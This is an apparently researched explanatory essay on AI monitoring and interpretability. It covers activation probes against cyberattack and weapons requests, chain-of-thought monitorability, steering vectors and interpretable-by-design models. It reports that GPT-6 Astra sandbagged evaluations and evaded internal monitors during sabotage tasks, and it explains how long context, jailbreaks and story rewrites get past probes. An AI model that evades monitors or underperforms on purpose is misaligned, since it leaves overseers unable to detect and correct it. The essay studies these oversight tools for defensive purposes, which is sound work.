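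### A weighted sum and a threshold

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. The model computes an activation hⱼ for every token j anyway, so the probe only has to multiply the entries of that vector by learned weights w and add up the results. For a prompt of n tokens, the average score is

s = b + (1/n) Σⱼ w · hⱼ

where b is a learned offset. A function σ converts s into a number between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alert if σ(s) is above a threshold τ. Suppose w is (2, −1), b is −1 and the prompt has a single token with the activation (1.5, 0.5). Then s = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and σ(s) is about 0.82, which triggers an alert if τ is 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also raises more false alarms.

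*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

When Smith and colleagues compared linear probes with SAE-based probes, the linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Here, the linear probe that averaged its scores across tokens missed 99% of attacks when the harmful request was surrounded by a lot of ordinary code, because averaging diluted the request's high scores. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 20 make up the harmful request. If each of those 20 scores 10 and every other token scores −1, the average is still about −1, almost the same as without the request.

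The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study instead takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a short harmful passage counts fully wherever it appears. But every additional window gives a harmless passage another chance to score highly by accident. One simpler probe, which used the highest value of a running average, caught 98% of the long attacks but also flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

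These are the error rates for the averaged linear probe, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers prompted to classify the same requests:

| Type of input | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests within long code | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
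| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe did better than the language model on known jailbreaks but missed twice as many of the rewritten requests. It also missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test, even though its training data included such attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied only what users send to the model, so a probe of this kind does not check whether the model's answer is harmful.

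Training on long prompts also helps. It cut one probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Running a trained probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same prompt.

### When harmful requests are rare

Even a small false-alarm rate can swamp a monitor. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million requests, it will produce

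correct alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only 90 of about 10,090 alerts are correct, or roughly 1 in 100. If the system refused every request that triggered an alert, nearly all the refused requests would be harmless.

A second check can improve this considerably. If it also detected 90% of harmful requests, raised a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones and erred independently of the first, 81 correct alerts and about 10 false ones would remain. Two monitors that tended to make the same mistakes, as a model and its self-critique can, would do much worse.

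Kramár and colleagues built a system that accepts a request if their probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although these estimates were very uncertain.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of a Claude model. The probe runs at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

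This created a problem with the training labels, which described whole conversations. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one might go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards rating the shared opening as 50% likely to be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the third carries about 99% of the loss. The probe then incurs little loss for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a dangerous conversation, but a large loss for giving a high score anywhere in a harmless one.

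They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public set of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate language-model classifier did. But its scores matched the classifiers' scores less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other, which makes it useful to combine with them.

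In the full system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the probe's alerts led to a refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first version of the safeguards.

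The clearest gain is that the new system uses less computation. Anthropic emphasises that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the first version, but an intermediate system without a probe had already reached 0.036%. If only 1 query in 100,000 were harmful, at least 98% of the new system's refusals would be mistakes, even if it caught every harmful query.

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the full system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight. The intermediate system had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. If the full system were no more secure than the intermediate one, attackers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in that many attempts, so the improvement could easily be luck. Anthropic calls the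 result a "detection rate" of 0.005 per thousand attempts, but this is the rate at which attackers discovered successful strategies, not the share of harmful requests that the system catches.

OpenAI uses activation classifiers to look for misconduct by the model itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes classifiers that run at every token the model generates and refer suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

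This monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, far more than Anthropic's safeguards do. An agent can also continue for up to an hour after the system first detects a problem, which is too slow to stop a payment or the deletion of a file.

### Adding a vector to the activations

To build a steering vector, researchers collect pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour. For the medical assistant, each pair might contain the same objection from a user, followed in one case by a reply that abandons the advice and in the other by a reply that maintains it. The researchers record the activations at a chosen layer for both sets and subtract one average from the other:

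v = mean(h_maintains) − mean(h_abandons)

While the model runs, they add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes the model more strongly towards maintaining the advice, and a negative α pushes it the other way. A developer can turn the effect off at any time.

Steering assumes that adding the same vector has roughly the same effect on different inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and found substantial limitations. Vectors often worked outside the setting they came from, but for several concepts they failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. A vector was somewhat more likely to work in a new setting if the model already behaved similarly there. Even within the original setting, accidental biases could strongly affect how well steering worked on a given input.

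*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for the cause of this unreliability in the pairs of examples used to build the vector. One useful measure is the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. For example, if two pairs give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their average is (1, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.98 with it. Two pairs with the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but the similarity is only 0.45. Both sets therefore produce the same steering vector, but in the second set it matches neither pair's difference closely.

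Across different ways of writing the prompts, vectors worked more reliably when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two behaviours formed clearly separate clusters. A developer can calculate both measures before using a vector to see whether it may be unreliable, although these statistical associations do not guarantee that any particular vector will work.

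Even a reliable vector could, like a broad edit, make the assistant ignore new symptoms. A developer could add the vector only when a probe detects an objection without new medical information, but the probe would then have to distinguish such objections from those that do contain new information, which is difficult. When it made a mistake, the vector would be added or left out wrongly.

### Showing internal readings to users

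The same kind of vector can also be used for measurement. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built an interface at the MIT Media Lab for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt. They made vectors for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy from pairs of system prompts that encourage opposite behaviour. The interface measures how far the activation at the last token of the user's prompt extends along each vector and shows the results in a circular chart.

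A study with 80 participants compared this interface with one that showed no internal readings. The participants misjudged the strength of 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Those who saw the readings trusted the system significantly more. People liked the interface, but it did not change how they revised their designs.

Higher trust is good if the chatbot deserves it, but the increase here is worrying because it came without any sign that people were using the information to correct their chatbots. The study also judged participants against the trait activations, which are read from the prompt alone, before any conversation begins. A prompt might score low for sycophancy even though the chatbot gives in after several objections. A reassuring chart could then make the designer less likely to test the chatbot.

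### Reading the chain of thought

People can read a model's chain of thought without special tools. An agent that plans to cheat on a test may write down the plan before carrying it out, which gives a monitor time to intervene. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers describe this kind of monitoring as a promising new approach. They had found that as reinforcement learning scaled up, agents found more complex ways to cheat that were harder to detect, and they doubted that people could keep monitoring for these manually.

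The best reason to rely on a chain of thought is that a model sometimes needs the text to complete a task. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform before producing a token. For a longer calculation, it can write down intermediate results and read them back. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence from Emmons and colleagues that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation. The experiments with planted hints showed that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced an answer, but following a hint takes almost no calculation, so a model can do it without writing anything. Planning a complicated act of sabotage should be much harder to do that way.

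OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit most of the computation and still reveal misconduct.

OpenAI found that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not seem to reduce monitorability much.

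*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes this kind of monitoring as a fragile opportunity. Nothing guarantees that models will keep reasoning in language people understand. They could stop if developers change how they reward models or adopt architectures that do more of the reasoning in activations. Developers who want to preserve monitorability therefore have to measure it and consider it when they choose how to train and build a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes an inexpensive check that uses a language model to score how legible a chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers.

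### How training can spoil the signal

A model trained to avoid triggering a monitor may learn to evade detection without giving up the behaviour that the monitor was meant to detect. This applies both to probes and to monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Developers may be tempted to use a good detector of misconduct as a source of training feedback, but doing so could make the detector less reliable.

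OpenAI says it aims to keep chains of thought hidden from the automated graders that assign rewards during reinforcement learning. In May 2026, it reported that it had accidentally exposed them to graders during some of the training for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear drop in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough such pressure would damage monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis.

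Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A policy of leaving the chain of thought alone therefore protects it only if developers check that their training code follows the policy.

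### The fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The finding is good for monitoring because a model that can't control what it writes while reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan there. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

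When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the idea that models need to write out their steps on harder tasks.

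OpenAI emphasises that its findings come mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the model's system card as saying that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

The same overview reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but the fall in monitorability makes it harder to interpret. If the flags depended partly on what the models wrote while reasoning, some of the improvement could reflect a less revealing chain of thought rather than better behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish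 that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider its results together with the limits of monitoring.

A model's architecture may also reduce how much of its reasoning a monitor can read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a "looped" transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can perform more steps before it writes a token. Part of Astra's reasoning therefore does not appear in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, and other OpenAI researchers criticised the first news report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

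OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Activation probes are an obvious candidate, since they don't require the model to put its reasoning into words. But a probe has to learn from labelled examples, and a developer who can no longer read a model's plans will find it harder to tell which examples to label as misconduct.

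## Models built to be interpretable

A developer who can't read a finished model's plans could instead build a model that people can read from the start. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* calls a design intrinsic if its interpretable parts are part of the computation that produces its output, so that changing one directly changes the output. A probe doesn't qualify, because deleting it would leave the model's answers unchanged.

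### Calculating an answer from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first stage, g, reads the input x and gives a value to each concept on a fixed list. The second, f, calculates the output from those values and nothing else:

c = g(x)
y = f(c)

Suppose the medical assistant only has to decide whether to send a user to hospital, and that it uses three concepts, each with the value 0 or 1:

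score = 3 × (lost consciousness) + 2 × (chest pain) − 2.5 × (user disagrees) − 1

The assistant recommends the hospital if the score is above zero. When the user reports fainting, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. When the user objects, the score falls to 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the assistant withdraws its advice.

A developer can read the reason from the formula without activation patching, and can set the third weight to zero if they dislike it. The score then stays at 2 after an objection, in this and every later conversation. Fact editors could not make this correction because they had no single key for all the ways users object, but here the objection has its own weight.

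The bottleneck also discards information. If a user mentions a numb arm, the assistant can't take it into account, because the list has no such concept. The survey describes this as a common trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### How unlabelled information leaks through

Now suppose the designers leave "user disagrees" off the list, and let each concept take any value between 0 and 1. If they train both stages together on ratings that reward agreement, the model can still learn to give in. It only has to lower "lost consciousness" from 1 to 0.3 whenever a user objects:

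score = 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1

The assistant withdraws its advice as before. But a doctor who reads the concept values will think the model has become unsure whether the patient fainted, when the value for fainting actually encodes the user's objection. Researchers call this leakage, because the answer still depends on the concepts but the concepts no longer mean what their labels suggest.

Designers can limit leakage by rounding each value to 0 or 1, which leaves less room for a hidden signal. They can also train the first stage on concept labels alone, so that the second stage's answers don't influence its training. Both methods may reduce accuracy, because some of the leaked information is useful.

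Other designs add an unlabelled route on purpose. In a hybrid bottleneck, the output is y = f(c, z), where c holds the named concepts and z is a set of numbers without names. This recovers some of the lost performance, but z could subtract the 2.5 points for an objection without anyone seeing why. CB-LLM, a hybrid for language models, uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from z. That stops z from duplicating "lost consciousness", but z can still carry a concept that nobody put on the list.

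### Aligned explanations

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, define an explanation as aligned if the model computes its prediction from the explanation itself. In their notation, the prediction must have the form

ŷ = g(π(x), z)

Here z is a set of features that people fully understand, π(x) is the importance the model gives each feature for this input, and g is a simple operation such as a weighted sum. (These letters have different meanings in the bottleneck formulas.) The hospital formula fits this form, with its weights as π and its concepts as z, but it qualifies only if people fully understand the concepts. If "lost consciousness" also encodes the user's objection, they do not. Lobet and Chiaromonte make this criticism of models with learned concepts, since an opaque network still produces the values that the readable formula combines.

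They avoid learned concepts by using the pixels of an image as the features. Their network computes a coefficient for every pixel and adds up the products:

ŷ = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) zᵢ

In one test, the network had to detect whether an image contained a triangle, and its coefficients should have picked out the triangle's pixels. A version with a very simple final stage classified the images accurately, but its coefficients located triangles hardly better than chance. They were useless as an explanation, even though they produced the prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte think the network reached its answer early on and then encoded it in coefficients with no visual meaning.

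A better final stage largely solved the problem. Showing the network where the triangles were in 25 images, 3% of the training set, improved the explanations further. These networks took about twice as long to train as ordinary ones.

All the experiments used images, but a language model could fail in the same way. It might compute an answer, then assign the whole score to a full stop. Alignment guarantees that an explanation is connected to the output, but people still have to check that the explanation makes sense.

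### Five places to build in readability

Concept bottlenecks are one of five kinds of design in the survey:

| Design principle | Example | What people can read | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input | Each input's contribution | Simple versions are too weak for language |
| Concept alignment | Concept bottlenecks | The value of each named concept | The list may leave out useful information |
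| Separable representations | Backpack models, which add up vectors for the senses of each word | The senses behind a prediction | Fixed senses may combine in ways a sum can't express |
| Explicit modules | Mixtures of experts, which send each input to a few subnetworks | Which subnetworks handled the input | Routing makes training harder |
| Induced sparsity | Transformers with few nonzero weights | The remaining connections | Current hardware runs them inefficiently |

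Being able to see a model's structure doesn't always reveal what its parts mean. Developers usually train mixtures of experts to spread work evenly among the experts, so knowing that expert 7 handled a question may explain very little. The survey also notes that researchers have tested most of these designs only on small or medium-sized models and have no agreed way to measure whether a design succeeded.

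### Removing most of a model's connections

The most detailed attempt to make a whole transformer readable comes from OpenAI. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for one concept to be spread over many neurons.

After every training step, the researchers kept the entries with the largest magnitudes in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of a matrix with the entries 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6 would leave 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.6. A later step could bring a weight back by making it large enough. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

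The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with the rest of the network frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

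The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures the average density of opening brackets in the text so far and chooses two if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens scores 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 scores 0.1, so the circuit closes both correctly. But a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 40 tokens scores only 0.05, so the circuit would close it with one bracket instead of two.

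Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then confirmed it in the full model. The same method also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Their explanation has better support than a plausible label would, because it predicted mistakes on inputs that nobody had tried.

The researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Freezing activations at their average is also a lenient test. A stricter one, causal scrubbing, replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs, and the circuits do not fully pass it.

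Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Gao and colleagues expect to improve the efficiency of sparse models but think they are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable.

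They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change made the dense model much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. They propose building sparse models like this for narrow subjects such as deception or refusal. This would take far less compute than training a sparse frontier model, but it gives up the design's main advantage, because the dense model would still produce the answers and researchers would again have to show that the sparse model works the same way.

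### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains only part of what its components do. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only 9. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether people can understand what a single weight does across all the text a model handles.

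The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a quotation mark". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not.

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.009, which recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, or 0.80. A rule needed at least 0.75 to count, and could apply to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test also required good average scores on ten new samples of text:

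| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python code) | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they differ only in sparsity. The percentages understate the benefit of sparsity, because the sparse model has only about 2% as many nonzero weights as the dense one. For every 1,000 weights in the dense model, about 985 have no reliable rule. The sparse model has about 20 weights for every 1,000 in the dense model, and about 18 of them have no reliable rule. Most of the sparse model's nonzero weights therefore remain unexplained. Even where a rule exists, it describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

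### Built-in concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model

The largest language model with built-in concepts appears to be Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay revised in March 2026, the company's chief executive, Adebayo (2024), calls it the first large-scale language model that is interpretable by design. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It divides every prediction into contributions from about 33,000 concepts supplied by the company, 100,000 discovered during training, and a residual.

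According to Guide Labs, Steerling-8B performs about as well as models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data. The company also reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs at runtime cut the rate of such outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. If these figures hold up, built-in concepts reduce efficiency far less than sparse weights do, although 29% is still a high rate of harmful output.

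The company has published the weights and code, so outsiders can run their own tests. A useful test would measure how much of each harmful answer's score came from the residual, and check whether suppressing a concept still worked after a user rephrased the request.

The discovered concepts include one for British spelling and one for "you" across six languages. Nobody chose these in advance, so people have to work out what they mean after training, much as they label SAE features. In this respect, the model is more like an ordinary one than it first seems.

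### Whether the cost is worth paying

The argument for these designs is that an explanation must match the output if the output is calculated from it. Adebayo illustrates the alternative with an image classifier. He filled its last layer with random numbers, and fifteen methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still produced plausible pictures. In the hospital formula, random weights would change both the explanation and the answer.

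hisku, in *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay without experiments, argues that the cost doesn't have to be zero, only small enough to be worth paying. Developers already give up some capability for other kinds of safety training.

The same essay also makes a good case against building models to be interpretable. Superposition is an efficient way to store many features in a limited space, so preventing it could reduce performance most in the largest models. A model trained to score well on a measure of interpretability may also do so without becoming easier to understand. For example, a neuron that responds to exactly one arbitrary token is perfectly specific but doesn't help people understand the model.

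Ordinary training can also make a network designed to be interpretable harder to interpret. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that a network can keep the structure of a known algorithm while its weights drift until they no longer carry it out. To prevent this, they start from weights that implement the algorithm exactly and limit how far training can move them. They applied this method to texture classification, where a suitable algorithm already existed, but nobody has one for general conversation.

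The balance of these arguments depends on the task. For a narrow decision such as hospital triage, experts can list most of the relevant concepts, and a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for a formula they can correct. A general assistant needs more concepts than anyone can list. Designers can make up the difference with discovered concepts, side channels and residuals, but each of these weakens the guarantee that justified the loss of accuracy.

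### Readable computations and readable goals

For alignment, a readable computation would be most valuable if it revealed what a model is trying to achieve. In simple cases it can. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level because the coin had always been there during training. Suppose a concept bottleneck had controlled it:

score for moving right = w₁ × (coin to the right) + w₂ × (end of level to the right)

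During training the two concepts always had the same value, so only the sum of their weights affected behaviour. An agent with weights of 2 and 0 would play the training levels the same way as an agent with weights of 0 and 2, but a developer could tell which one had the coin as its goal by reading the weights.

This works only if someone included "end of level" as a concept. If "coin to the right" were the only concept, its detector might learn to respond to the wall at the end of the level. The formula would then appear to describe an agent that pursues coins, and the concept's name would hide the agent's unexpected goal.

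Goals are harder to find in a system that plans over many steps. An agent might request access to a server, copy a file and delete a log, and the list of active concepts at each step might show a sensible reason for it. The purpose lies in how the steps fit together, which a breakdown of one token's score doesn't show. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, however few connections the models use.

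People still need an outside standard to judge what they find in an interpretable model. The bracket circuit just compares an average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues could tell that its behaviour on long lists was a mistake only because Python's rules determine how a list must end.
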